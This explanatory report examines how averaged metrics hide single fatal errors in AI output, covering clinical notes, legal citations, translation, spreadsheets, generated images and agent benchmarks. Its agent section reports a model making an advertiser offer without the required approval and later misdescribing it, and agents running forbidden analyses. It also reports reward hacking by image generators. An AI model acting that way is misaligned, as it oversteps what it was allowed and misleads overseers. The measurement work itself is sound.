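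The share of claims that are wrong can be close to the share of responses with a major error. In OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, GPT-5 with reasoning got 4.5 percent of claims wrong, and 4.8 percent of its responses had a major error. At about seven and a half claims per response, that is roughly one wrong claim for every three responses. Most of the wrong claims must therefore have been minor or have appeared in the same response as other wrong claims. OpenAI's older o3 model got 12.7 percent of claims wrong, and 22.0 percent of its responses had a major error.

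The ratio between the two measures isn't stable, though, so an evaluator can't convert a claim rate into a response rate with a fixed multiplier. Aigazine, a news site, took figures from the charts in the later system card and gives 1.1 percent of claims and 7.3 percent of responses for GPT-5 with reasoning, and 0.8 and 5.8 percent for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. The GPT-5 claim rate is about three-quarters lower than in the earlier chart, while the response rate is about 50 percent higher. Changes in the prompts, the grader or the model version could have contributed.

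Improvements can also look different on the two measures. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports that the model's claims were 33 percent less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its responses were only 18 percent less likely to contain any error. Longer responses could explain the difference, but so could the use of prompts where users had flagged factual errors. Suppose GPT-5.2 averaged 1.5 false claims per response on these prompts, and errors were independent. Then 77.7 percent of its responses would contain an error. Cutting false claims by 33 percent would lower that to 63.4 percent, a fall of 18 percent, because many of the removed errors would have been in responses that still contained another one.

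News reports often do not specify whether a hallucination rate is the share of claims that are wrong or the share of responses that contain an error. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's rate had fallen from 12.2 to 4.2 percent, but did not say which it meant. If 4.2 percent of claims were wrong and errors were independent, 82 percent of 40-claim memos would contain at least one error. If 4.2 percent of responses contained an error, about 96 percent would have none, though typical responses are much shorter than a 40-claim memo.

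### Clinical notes

Doctors increasingly use AI to turn a recorded consultation into a written note. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Elham Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians compare 450 such notes with the transcripts. The clinicians looked for hallucinations (sentences the transcript did not support) and omissions of relevant information. An error was *major* if leaving it uncorrected could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

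Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47 percent) were hallucinated, and 84 of those hallucinations were major. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the notes omitted 1,712 that mattered (3.45 percent), and 286 of those omissions were major. Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but there were more than three times as many major omissions, and a method that checks only what the notes contain would miss all of them.

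A major hallucination rate of 0.65 percent per sentence amounts to 0.19 per note, so nearly one note in five would contain a major hallucination if no note had more than one. Adding major omissions brings the average to 0.82 major errors per note. If these errors were independent, only 44 percent of notes would have none. Clustering would raise that share, but the totals don't show how much clustering there was. The study also pooled 18 experimental set-ups, including some that the researchers later improved, so these figures are not error rates for any particular product.

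Having clinicians read every sentence is expensive, so many evaluations use a language model as the checker. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested how far such a checker can be trusted. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart-disease guidelines from memory, and GPT-4.1 mini then checked each claim against the guidelines. The researchers went through all 606 claims that the checker had flagged on its first pass, and a doctor confirmed those that looked like real errors:

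- 284 were real errors.
- 235 were mistakes by the checker.
- 50 differed from the guideline because they followed another source.
- 37 matched a different version of the guideline.

Treating every error the checker reported as real would have roughly doubled the error count. A single run also caught only 36 to 41 percent of the real errors the audit identified, although three runs combined caught 71 to 80 percent. The doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without knowing the checker's verdict. Based on that review, an estimated 3.2 percent of accepted claims were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 0.7 to 6.7 percent.

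If a checker flags correct claims as wrong, a system that acts on those flags can introduce new errors. In this study, a model rewrote the flagged claims and checked the answer again, and the rewriting introduced 35 percent of the real errors in the final answers. The checker was a small model, and a stronger one would probably do better, but a published rate of wrong claims means little until someone has checked a sample of the verdicts by hand.

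### Court filings

A lawyer who cites a court decision vouches that it exists. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a US federal appeals court referred a lawyer for possible discipline because a brief cited one decision that ChatGPT had invented. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited several invented decisions. The judge did so partly because the lawyers had stood by the decisions after the other side questioned whether they existed.

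One invented citation makes a legal brief unfit to file, even if the other 29 citations, or 97 percent, are real. The surrounding argument may still be sound, and another decision may well support the same point, but once the invented citation is discovered, the judge has a reason to distrust the rest of the brief. If an AI system invented 1 percent of its citations, each independently of the others, about a quarter of its 30-citation briefs would contain at least one invented citation.

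Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025. This shows that the problem is common enough to occupy courts in many places, but it can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and courts don't catch every invented citation.

An invented citation is easy to check because one only has to find out whether the decision exists. Misreading a real decision can do as much harm and is harder to detect, since someone has to read the decision. Judging the quality of an argument is harder still. Nagl describes an experiment in which 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 German law exam scripts using a model solution. The highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.5 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18. A gate on invented citations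 would therefore be much more consistent than a gate on whether an argument is persuasive.

### Translations and the missing "not"

Translators have long had to deal with errors of very different severity. Under *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), a widely used framework, an annotator compares the translation with the original and marks each *error span*, the exact words that are wrong. The annotator also gives the error a category, such as accuracy, terminology or style, and a severity. Common weights are 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, meaning an error that could cause serious harm or make the text unfit for its purpose. A simple version of the score is

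100 × (1 − penalty points / number of words).

Suppose a translation of a 1,000-word leaflet is perfect except that it leaves out the "not" in the warning "Do not take this medicine if you are pregnant". A second translation gets the warning right but has 30 minor errors, such as misplaced commas and stiff phrases.

| Translation | Penalty points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minor errors | 30 | 97.0 |
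| Missing "not", rated critical | 25 | 97.5 |
| Missing "not", rated major | 5 | 99.5 |

The leaflet that tells pregnant women to take the medicine scores higher even if the annotator rates the error critical. In a 10,000-word document, the same critical error would lower the score by only a quarter of a point.

Raising the weight wouldn't fully solve this, because a long enough text can dilute any fixed penalty. MQM therefore allows evaluators to fail a translation automatically for a single critical error, whatever its score. This gate makes the annotator's choice between "major" and "critical" matter far more than the score does. The choice depends on how people will use the text. For example, dropping "not" from "Why not visit our website?" is embarrassing but harmless.

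Researchers who compare translation systems often leave out the critical level of error severity. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag and colleagues (2021) gave 5 points to a major error, 1 to most minor errors and 0.1 to minor punctuation errors, and reserved 25 for passages too garbled to count as translations. A missing "not" adds the same penalty as five awkward phrases. In a test set of 1,000 passages, that one error raises a system's average penalty by 0.005 points. The average is a reasonable way to find the better system overall, but a hospital can't tell from it how often a translated leaflet would reverse a warning.

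A word missing from a translation is hard to see because the translated sentence is fluent and contains no wrong word. The annotator has to mark the omission in the original instead. A patient who reads only the translation has nothing to compare it with.

### Spreadsheets

In a spreadsheet, a wrong cell can change every cell that depends on it. Raymond Panko, who has studied spreadsheet errors since the 1990s, applied the independence formula to them. If the error rate per cell is *p*, a final figure that depends on *n* cells is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

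In *Hitting the Wall* (1998), Panko and Sprague had students build a small spreadsheet to price the construction of a wall, a task that needed almost no specialist knowledge. The students made errors in about 2 percent of cells, and 35 percent of the spreadsheets were wrong. If errors occurred independently at that rate, 35 percent of results that depended on 21 cells would be wrong, rising to 87 percent for results that depended on 100 cells.

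Working spreadsheets are usually much larger than the students' models. Panko's *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* (1998, later updated) collects audits of spreadsheets in use, and close to nine in ten of those examined since 1995 contained errors. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2009) traced the effects of errors in 25 spreadsheets from five organizations. Many of the errors changed no numbers, and others affected only unimportant parts, but some substantially changed key results. Panko's formula gives the share of spreadsheets with an error anywhere in the chain, so the share with an error that would mislead a decision is lower.

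OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) describes an internal test in which models do the spreadsheet work of a junior investment banker, such as building a linked set of financial statements for a large company. GPT-5.2 with reasoning averaged 68.4 percent per task, up from 59.1 percent for GPT-5.1, and the Pro version averaged 71.7 percent. An average of 68.4 percent could mean that about two-thirds of the workbooks were perfect and the rest worthless, or that every workbook was about two-thirds right and a bank could use none of them without repairs.

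*SpreadsheetBench*, by Ma and colleagues (2024), takes questions from Excel forums and tests each solution on several versions of the workbook with different values. The "soft" score gives credit for each version that comes out right, and the "hard" score requires all of them to be right. Changing the values reveals when a model has typed the correct total into a cell instead of writing a formula, an error that can go unnoticed until someone changes an input.

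### Files that must agree

Professional work often consists of several documents that depend on one another. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 11 such projects, which 13 experts helped to reconstruct from real work. They include a refinancing, an audit, a set of legal agreements and a drug-safety report. Together, the projects have 150 subtasks and require 111 final files. Almost two-thirds of the source files arrive after the agent has started, so it has to keep revising its earlier work. The agent also builds on its own files throughout, and the benchmark does not replace faulty ones with reference versions.

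Each subtask gets a score when the agent submits it. At the end, a second evaluation covers the quality of the final files, whether they agree with one another, and whether the client could accept the package as a whole. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score for final delivery, 65.0 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 63.7. All seven systems scored lower on final delivery than on their subtasks, by 11.3 to 18.5 points.

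High scores on subtasks were a poor predictor of a high score on the final package. Claude Opus 5 scored at least 90 on half of its subtasks, but none of the 77 final packages from the seven systems reached 90. The highest scored 87.3, and only ten reached 75. In the financial due-diligence project, Claude's subtasks averaged 88.4, but its final package scored 54.6.

The scores don't support attributing the whole drop to files that contradict each other. Consistency between files averaged 50.9 to 73.0, depending on the system, while the quality of the individual files averaged only 38.1 to 65.7. The final evaluation also uses different criteria from the subtasks and applies some of them to later versions of the files, so part of the drop may come from stricter marking. Consistent files can also be wrong, since an agent can copy the same wrong figure into all of them.

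#### Fatal gates

The final score is the total weight of the criteria that the package meets, minus points for specified failures, as a percentage of the available points. Some criteria are *fatal gates*, which carry no weight but set the whole project's score to zero if triggered.

Liu and colleagues don't report how many gates were triggered, but two of the 77 final scores, Kimi K3's on the refinancing and GLM 5.2's on the drug-safety report, are exactly zero. Gates probably caused both, because a package can otherwise score zero only if deductions cancel all its credit. If so, gates were triggered in 2.6 percent of packages.

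Kimi's subtask scores on the refinancing were a poor predictor of its low final score. They averaged 44.3, close to the subtask averages of most other systems, whose final packages earned between 28 and 42 points. If Kimi had earned the average of those final scores, 37.2, its overall score would have risen from 59.4 to about 62.8, moving it from fourth place to third.

The other 75 packages were not necessarily usable, because a package with many serious faults can avoid every gate and score 30. The gates also depend on an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, which experts agreed with on 93.3 percent of 478 decisions about one system's work on three projects. Occasional wrong verdicts may largely cancel out over many criteria, but a single wrong verdict on a gate would make a system fail the whole project.

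#### Corrections that stop halfway

In the due-diligence project, the client corrected a planned payment from 48.4 million to 42.5 million yuan. GLM 5.2 recorded the new amount in the workbook's change note but left the old one in the schedule that feeds the calculations. Someone who read the note would reasonably assume that the workbook was up to date, but the analysis still used a figure 5.9 million yuan too high. Replacing one number would fix the schedule, but a reader would first have to compare the schedule with the note to find the error.

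GPT-5.6 Sol made a similar error in the audit. According to its summary, no one had verified that the data were complete, so the audit could not establish that the control worked. The detailed workpaper for the same control still described the sample as complete. In another project, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote a closing memo confirming that some data had arrived, but its task list still described those data as missing and holding up further work, so a client who followed the list would ask for data they already had.

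Carrying a correction through every affected file seems to be harder than responding to the reviewer's comments. In the audit, all seven systems met the four criteria that directly addressed those comments. Four systems also carried their corrections into the other affected files, but only one let a reader trace the changes from file to file.

Agents can also repair their own work before delivery. In an investigation of suspicious payments, Claude Opus 5 scored zero on the second subtask because it had not submitted a required workbook. During the third subtask it noticed that the workbook was missing and rebuilt it, with 3,327 transactions. Its final package scored 84.1, the highest of any system on that project. Its subtask average still included the zero, although the client would have received the workbook.

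## Images and video with one bad region

A picture has no separate claims to count, so most image metrics compare pixels, small patches or whole collections, and average the results. Suppose a company orders an AI-generated portrait for its website that is flawless except for a six-fingered hand covering 1 percent of the pixels. If an evaluator scores every pixel from 0 to 100, giving the hand 0 and everything else 100, the portrait averages 99 even though the company can't use it.

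Most defects in generated images are small. For *AGIDefect-4K*, Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had people outline the defects in 3,000 flawed images. More than 85 percent of the outlined regions covered less than 5 percent of the image. Image researchers usually use "artifact" to mean such a flaw, not the whole image.

### What the common metrics average

*Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID) compares a collection of generated images with a collection of real ones. A neural network called Inception turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers that describe its content. If *μ* is the mean of these lists for a collection and Σ is their covariance, the distance is

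|*μ*₁ − *μ*₂|² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

A lower distance is better. FID can detect a generator whose images are all blurry or too alike, but it doesn't score individual images. In a collection of 10,000 images, the portrait has a weight of one ten-thousandth in the mean.

Other metrics, such as *structural similarity* (SSIM), compare an image with a reference version of it. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and averages the results, with 1 meaning identical. For *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) built more than 10,000 pairs of images of people, adding an anatomical error to one image in each pair. SSIM averaged 0.53 inside the altered regions and 0.98 outside them. If the altered region covered 1 percent of a picture, the error would lower the overall score only from 0.983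 to about 0.978. SSIM also usually can't be used on a newly generated portrait, because there is no reference version to compare it with.

Text-image similarity scores such as CLIPScore turn the picture and its caption into two lists of numbers and measure how closely the lists align. This gives one number for the whole picture, so a picture of a woman waving a six-fingered hand still matches the caption "a woman waving".

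### Marking the bad region

The most detailed record of a local defect is a *mask*, which marks every pixel in the defect. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts*, had 12 annotators draw masks on more than 3,000 images from 13 generators. Three annotators worked on each image in turn, adding whatever the previous ones had missed. They marked 18,202 defects in seven categories. Distorted edges and shapes made up 56 percent, while violations of physics, such as impossible reflections, made up less than 2 percent.

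Researchers can train a model to predict the mask from an image. One such model, by Xiao and colleagues, marked 45 percent of the defective pixels, and 40 percent of the pixels it marked were defective. It found half of the pixels in distorted edges and shapes but only 0.3 percent of those in violations of physics. Another mask model, LEGION, marked a defect in every image, including real photographs, probably because its developers trained it only on generated images.

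Even with a perfect mask, evaluators have to choose how to score the image. One common score is the share of the image's area that is defective. For the portrait, that share is 1 percent, which hides the defective hand just as the average did.

Drawing masks is slow, so some researchers ask people only to click on defects. Software spreads each click over the surrounding pixels and combines the clicks into a *heatmap*. A model trained on these heatmaps can predict one for a new image. In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected clicks from 29 people on 600 images of complex scenes.

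Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where, What, Why, and Importance* that the size of a hot spot on a heatmap depends on the radius chosen for the clicks, not on the extent of the defect. A heatmap also doesn't show each defect's type or severity, so a hot spot over a crowd could mean one ruined face or ten slightly odd ones.

Their own model instead gives each defect a box, a type, a description and an importance from 1 to 100. An evaluator could reject any output with a defect above a chosen importance, although the importance measures the defect's effect on overall quality, not on a particular use. People also often disagree about where a defect is. When 16 new annotators redrew the boxes on the test images, their agreement with the original boxes was 0.28 for visual flaws and 0.41 for mismatches with the prompt, where 1 is perfect agreement.

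### Giving more weight to the worst parts

*Pooling* takes a map of local scores and combines them into one number. Researchers developed several alternatives to the plain average while studying compressed and noisy pictures, because a severe local fault can dominate a viewer's opinion. *Minkowski pooling* raises each local error *d* to a power *k*, averages the results and takes the *k*th root:

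(mean of *dᵏ*)^(1/*k*).

If the hand has an error of 1 and the rest of the portrait has none, the pooled error is 0.01 when *k* is 1, 0.1 when *k* is 2 and 0.32 when *k* is 4. As *k* grows, the pooled error approaches 1, the error of the worst region. In 2009, Moorthy and Bovik tried *percentile pooling*, which gives extra weight to the lowest-scoring few percent of regions, and found that it brought SSIM scores closer to people's ratings.

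In video, a defect can also be limited to a few frames. A ten-second clip at 24 frames per second has 240 frames. If a face is badly distorted in five of them, and those frames score 0 while the rest score 100, the average is 97.9, although viewers see the distorted face for a fifth of a second. A method that Park and colleagues published in 2013 gives more weight to the worst scores in both space and time.

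Pooling can emphasize a defect only if it shows up in the local scores. A six-fingered hand can be sharp, well lit and free of noise, so a metric designed for compression faults may give it a perfect score. Scoring frames one at a time also misses defects that are visible only across frames, such as a shirt that changes colour. A strict pooling rule can also fail a good picture because of one mistaken score.

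### Detecting that an image is defective

*ArtifactLens* (Burgess, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) uses the strictest worst-region rule. To decide whether an image contains a defect in human anatomy, the system runs a separate check for each type, such as a deformed hand or an extra arm. Each check crops the image to the relevant regions and gives every crop to a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. If the model reports a defect in any crop, the system flags the whole image.

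Burgess and colleagues combined five existing benchmarks, in each of which 50 to 70 percent of the images were defective. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 43.5 percent of the defective images with a plain prompt, and 90.6 percent inside ArtifactLens, which added worked examples and a tuned prompt. Its *precision*, the share of flagged images that were defective, fell from 81.7 to 75.5 percent. The system's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 0.817, the highest of any method tested.

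But a high F1 score is easy to get when most images are defective. The defect rates that Burgess and colleagues list for the five benchmarks average about 68 percent. At that rate, a program that flagged every image would score about 0.81. The published figures also imply that ArtifactLens wrongly flagged roughly 60 percent of the defect-free images, or about 30 percent if the true defect rate was only 50 percent.

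People had trouble with the task too. Ten people looked for defective hands in 600 of the images, and by majority vote they found 62 percent of those the benchmarks listed as defective. Small hands, blur, crowded scenes and artistic styles caused much of the disagreement.

A correct flag can also be based on the wrong evidence. *SALART-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 475 defective images and 475 comparison images. For 119 of the defective images, another model redrew one hand, foot or face in a generated picture. Annotators kept a result only if the redrawn region had one clear defect and the rest of the picture looked unchanged. Each original and its redrawn version therefore differ in a single region.

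The benchmark asks whether an image has an obvious defect, which part of the picture it is in, which box contains it and which description fits it. Human raters answered nearly everything correctly. The models did much worse:

| Model | Detection rate | False alarm rate on real photographs | All four answers correct on defective images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 49.7% | 53.3% |
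| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 6.7% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 0% | 1.9% |

The paired originals were even harder for the models. They were asked only the last three questions about these images, and the correct answer was always "none of these". Neither Gemini model answered all three correctly for any of the 119 originals. A repair tool that relied on such answers could redraw regions that had no defect. These models all date from early 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

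### How often generators produce defects

Researchers choose which images to include in a test set, so the share of defective images in it doesn't show how often a generator produces defects. Sheng and colleagues designed their dataset so that 75 percent of the images are defective, but they report defect rates of 4.5 to 15.2 percent for leading generators. Zhang, Sun and colleagues picked most of their defective images by hand from about 13,000 candidates.

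Raw counts of defects can mislead in the same way. Xiao and colleagues list 2,498 defects for Stable Diffusion 3 and 845 for the older SDXL. But they selected 400 images from Stable Diffusion 3 and only 200 from SDXL, so most of the difference comes from the number of images.

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 pictures of people and 100 have a defect. At the error rates estimated above, ArtifactLens would find about 91 of the defective pictures and wrongly flag between 260 and 550 of the 900 pictures without one. Most of the flagged pictures would be fine, even though three-quarters of those flagged in the benchmarks were defective.

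Estimates of generators' own defect rates vary enormously:

| Study | Type of prompt | Images with a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | Mixed, with 6% showing people | 4.5–15.2%, depending on the generator |
| Li and colleagues | People in varied poses | 41.7% for FLUX.1-dev, 87.3% for SDXL |
| Zhang, Yu and colleagues | Prompts written by users | 58.6% with a visual flaw |
| Hu and colleagues | Complex scenes | About 74% |

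The choice of prompts probably explains much of the variation. Hu and colleagues found that only 18 of roughly 300 pictures of people and hands were free of defects, compared with 136 of roughly 300 pictures of objects and scenes. The studies also used different standards. Li and colleagues relied on an AI judge that agreed with people 82 percent of the time, while Hu and colleagues counted an image as free of defects if most participants saw no noticeable defect.

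Not all of these defects would make an image unusable. The company could still publish a portrait with a warped leaf in the background. Most of the generators also date from 2025 or earlier, though newer ones still make local errors. Zhang, Sun and colleagues show a picture from OpenAI's ChatGPT Image 2 with several faults in an otherwise plausible scene, but one picture can't establish how often that happens.

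### Whether preference scores punish local defects

Developers often compare and train image generators with *preference scores*. People see two images made from the same prompt and choose the better one, and a model learns to predict their choices by giving each image a single number. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes one such model, trained on about 5 million votes. But each vote records only which image is better, so a portrait with a six-fingered hand can still win if the other portrait has one too.

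In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of images, each with one sound image and one defective image from the same prompt. The widely used Human Preference Score was higher for the sound image in 53 percent of pairs, which is close to chance. ImageReward was higher for the sound image in about two-thirds of pairs, while an aesthetics score was higher for the defective image in 58 percent. The images in a pair can differ in other ways, so people might sometimes have preferred the defective one overall. A score could then predict preference well and still be a poor way to screen images for use.

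Training on these scores can make the problem worse. Hong and colleagues trained a generator to maximize a preference score, a score for matching the prompt, or a combination of the two, and it produced distorted and duplicated objects in all three cases. They then used about 200 labelled images to build a separate score for defects, which ranked the defect-free image higher in about 80 percent of pairs. The developers of the model trained on 5 million votes also combined preference with other rewards and a penalty.

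Li and colleagues found that reducing defects can lower a model's preference score. One of their training methods cut FLUX.1-dev's anatomical error rate from 41.7 to 29.3 percent, but its score on HPSv3, a newer preference model, fell from 10.31 to 9.68. A developer choosing by that score would have kept the original model, which produced malformed bodies more often. They attribute the lower score to a real loss of overall quality. Their final method avoided that loss, with an error rate of 28.9 percent and a score of 10.36.

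In the study by Sheng and colleagues, people gave defective images lower quality ratings on average, and gave the lowest ratings to those with defects in bodies or faces. Yet they rated some defective images as highly as flawless ones. Neither the ratings nor the votes show whether anyone would publish the picture, so it is unclear how far people's preferences differ from their practical needs.

### Repair by inpainting

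*Inpainting* regenerates a selected region of an image, using a text prompt and the surrounding pixels, and leaves the rest unchanged. A designer who notices the six-fingered hand can select it, generate several replacements and keep a good one. If each attempt worked 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, five attempts would produce at least one good hand 99 percent of the time.

That designer can fix the hand in a few minutes, although the portrait still counts against the usable rate as delivered. A system that publishes thousands of advertisements without review can't make that repair unless a detector finds the bad hand first. When repair is this quick, most of the work is in finding the defect.

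Hu and colleagues combined the two steps. Their model predicted where the defects were, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 redrew those areas. They show four examples that look better after the repair, but don't give a success rate.

Automatic scores may not be a reliable way to judge inpainted images. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) used several scoring models to choose training examples for an inpainting model, then used the same scorers to judge the results. If a scorer is reliable, a model trained on the examples it selected should score well on it. But with CLIPScore and two other scorers, the trained model sometimes scored lower than a model without this training or one trained on randomly chosen examples.

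Inpainting can also add defects to a good image. The defects in SalArt-VQA's 119 edited images came from an ordinary inpainting model, and the prompts never asked for errors. The researchers deliberately kept the failures, so these images don't show how often inpainting goes wrong. Someone still has to inspect the repaired region, though.

Some defects can't be fixed by redrawing one region. About half of the images that Hu and colleagues generated with Google's Imagen had a problem with the whole picture, often an artificial, computer-generated look. In video, a redrawn hand also has to match the hand in the frames before and after it.

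Inpainting, which fills a region with plausible content, is least useful when the defect is hard to see. A plausible result is enough for a portrait but not for a diagram that teaches medical students the bones of the hand. A designer might not notice a missing bone, and the redrawn region could be wrong too.

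## Agent runs and the single wrong action

An agent's mistakes can take effect while it is still working, because its actions include sending emails, changing records and paying bills. A designer, by contrast, can redraw a six-fingered hand before anyone else sees the portrait. An agent's later actions also build on earlier ones. If it notes the wrong date for a conference, it may book a hotel, order food and invite 200 people for that date without making any further mistakes.

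Some of an agent's wrong actions are easy to reverse. It can correct its own notes, or cancel a hotel booking for a fee. But if it emails one customer's prices to another, it can't undo the disclosure.

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a simulated workday in an organization where language models play the other employees. In one task, the agent is the programming director of a television station, and a network broadcast displaces a show that matters to an advertiser. The agent has to update the listings and tell its colleagues, but must not offer the advertiser a replacement slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed one of its three runs and made an unapproved offer in the other two. In one of those two, it later wrote that no replacement date was confirmed, but the advertiser had already replied as though the slot were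 available.

Someone can repair a fatal defect in a document, but the station can't unsend the email. It can only honour the offer or disappoint the advertiser.

### Scoring a run

In one of its failed runs, Astra met 11 of the task's 12 requirements, or 92 percent. An evaluator who scores runs by *step accuracy*, the share of steps or decisions that are right, would rate this one highly.

Another approach checks only the final state, such as the files, records and balances that the agent leaves behind. In *AgentWorld* by Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), a task can require an account balance of exactly $450, and the agent must meet all of a task's conditions to pass. This lets an agent take an unusual route or correct its own mistakes, which is reasonable when the mistakes leave no trace. But if an agent pays the wrong supplier, recovers the money and pays the right one, the balances end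 up correct even though the first supplier has now seen what the company pays a competitor.

To catch a single wrong action, the evaluator has to check both the final state and the run itself for forbidden side effects. Any prohibited act then fails the run, even if the final state is correct.

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents take forbidden steps in industrial data analysis. An agent works through a quality problem in stages, and the results of each stage determine whether the next analysis is valid. For instance, if a measuring gauge accounts for more than 30 percent of the variation in the measurements, the agent shouldn't analyse what causes the variation. The tasks include matched versions whose data call for opposite decisions at the same point. Across 13 models, agents were right 92 percent of the time when they should have continued and 19 percent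 of the time when they should not have.

Step accuracy would hide most of this problem. Continuing is correct in 248 of the 300 decisions in a full set of tasks, so an agent that always continued would be right 83 percent of the time. In 174 of the errors, the agent reported the correct test result and then ran the analysis that the result ruled out, so misreading the data does not explain these errors.

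The benchmark counts a forbidden analysis as an error even if the agent leaves it out of its report. Experts who read a sample of reports from 11 of the agents estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence at 47 percent of the points where the agent should have stopped or changed course, with an uncertainty range of 31 to 61 percent. That rate is bad, but well below the error rate in the runs themselves. For a manager who reads only the report, the strict rule overstates the problem, because an unused calculation does no harm beyond wasting some computing time. An email the agent sends, however, can do harm even if the report leaves it out.

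Telling agents that they were allowed to stop helped some of them but had a drawback. The top-ranked model's rate of correct decisions rose from 23 to 79 percent when it should not have continued, but fell from 82 to 67 percent when it should have continued.

### A half-life for agents

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a fatal mistake. METR measures this with a *time horizon*. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and the agent is usually several times faster.

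Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these results. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. This is the independence formula with minutes in place of claims. If *h* is the 50 percent horizon, the probability of completing a task of length *t* is

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

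The horizon then works like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

To find the horizon for any other success rate *p*, set *S*(*t*) equal to *p* and solve for *t*:

*t* = *h* × log₂(1/*p*).

Since log₂(1/0.8) is 0.322, the 80 percent horizon is 32 percent of the 50 percent horizon, and the same calculation puts the 99 percent horizon at 1.45 percent. The agent with a one-hour half-life would be 80 percent reliable on tasks of 19 minutes and 99 percent reliable on tasks of 52 seconds.

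Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one subtask fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. If so, even an agent with a long time horizon is unsuited to work where one wrong action ruins the whole task, unless the work is very short.

### Testing the half-life model

METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 59 minutes for 50 percent success and 15 minutes for 80 percent, a ratio of 25 percent. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted 32 percent, given how noisy the data were. For GPT-5, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) cites 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes from METR's report, a ratio of 18 percent. Both AI models succeeded less often on shorter tasks than predicted.

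In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a *Weibull* curve, which adds a parameter *k* that lets the risk change during the task:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*).

The risk is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. *k* was significantly below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower risk throughout, but *k* had hardly changed.

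METR uses a third curve, in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task length doubles. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6, which means that each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. The three curves agree at 50 percent by construction, but imply very different horizons at higher success rates:

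| Curve | 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 99% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 99% horizon if the 50% horizon is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 32% | 1.45% | 35 minutes |
| METR's curve, slope 0.6 | 20% | 0.50% | 12 minutes |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 15% | 0.09% | 2 minutes |

The last column roughly matches the newest models. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article about the update, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If the work-week figure is the 50 percent horizon, the same agent might be 99 percent reliable only on tasks that take a person between two minutes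 and half an hour.

If the doubling time holds and the curves keep their shape, these ratios imply that 99 percent reliability on tasks of any given length will arrive about 22 months after 50 percent reliability under constant risk, 28 months after it under METR's curve and 37 months after it under the Weibull curve.

It isn't clear which curve to trust. Ord notes that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull but finds the Weibull more plausible in principle, and concludes that 99 percent horizons are "deeply uncertain". In the fits Ord discusses, the two curves' 99 percent horizons differ by a factor of 20, more than the typical values in the table suggest. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 1 percent of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect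 agent would score only 99 percent.

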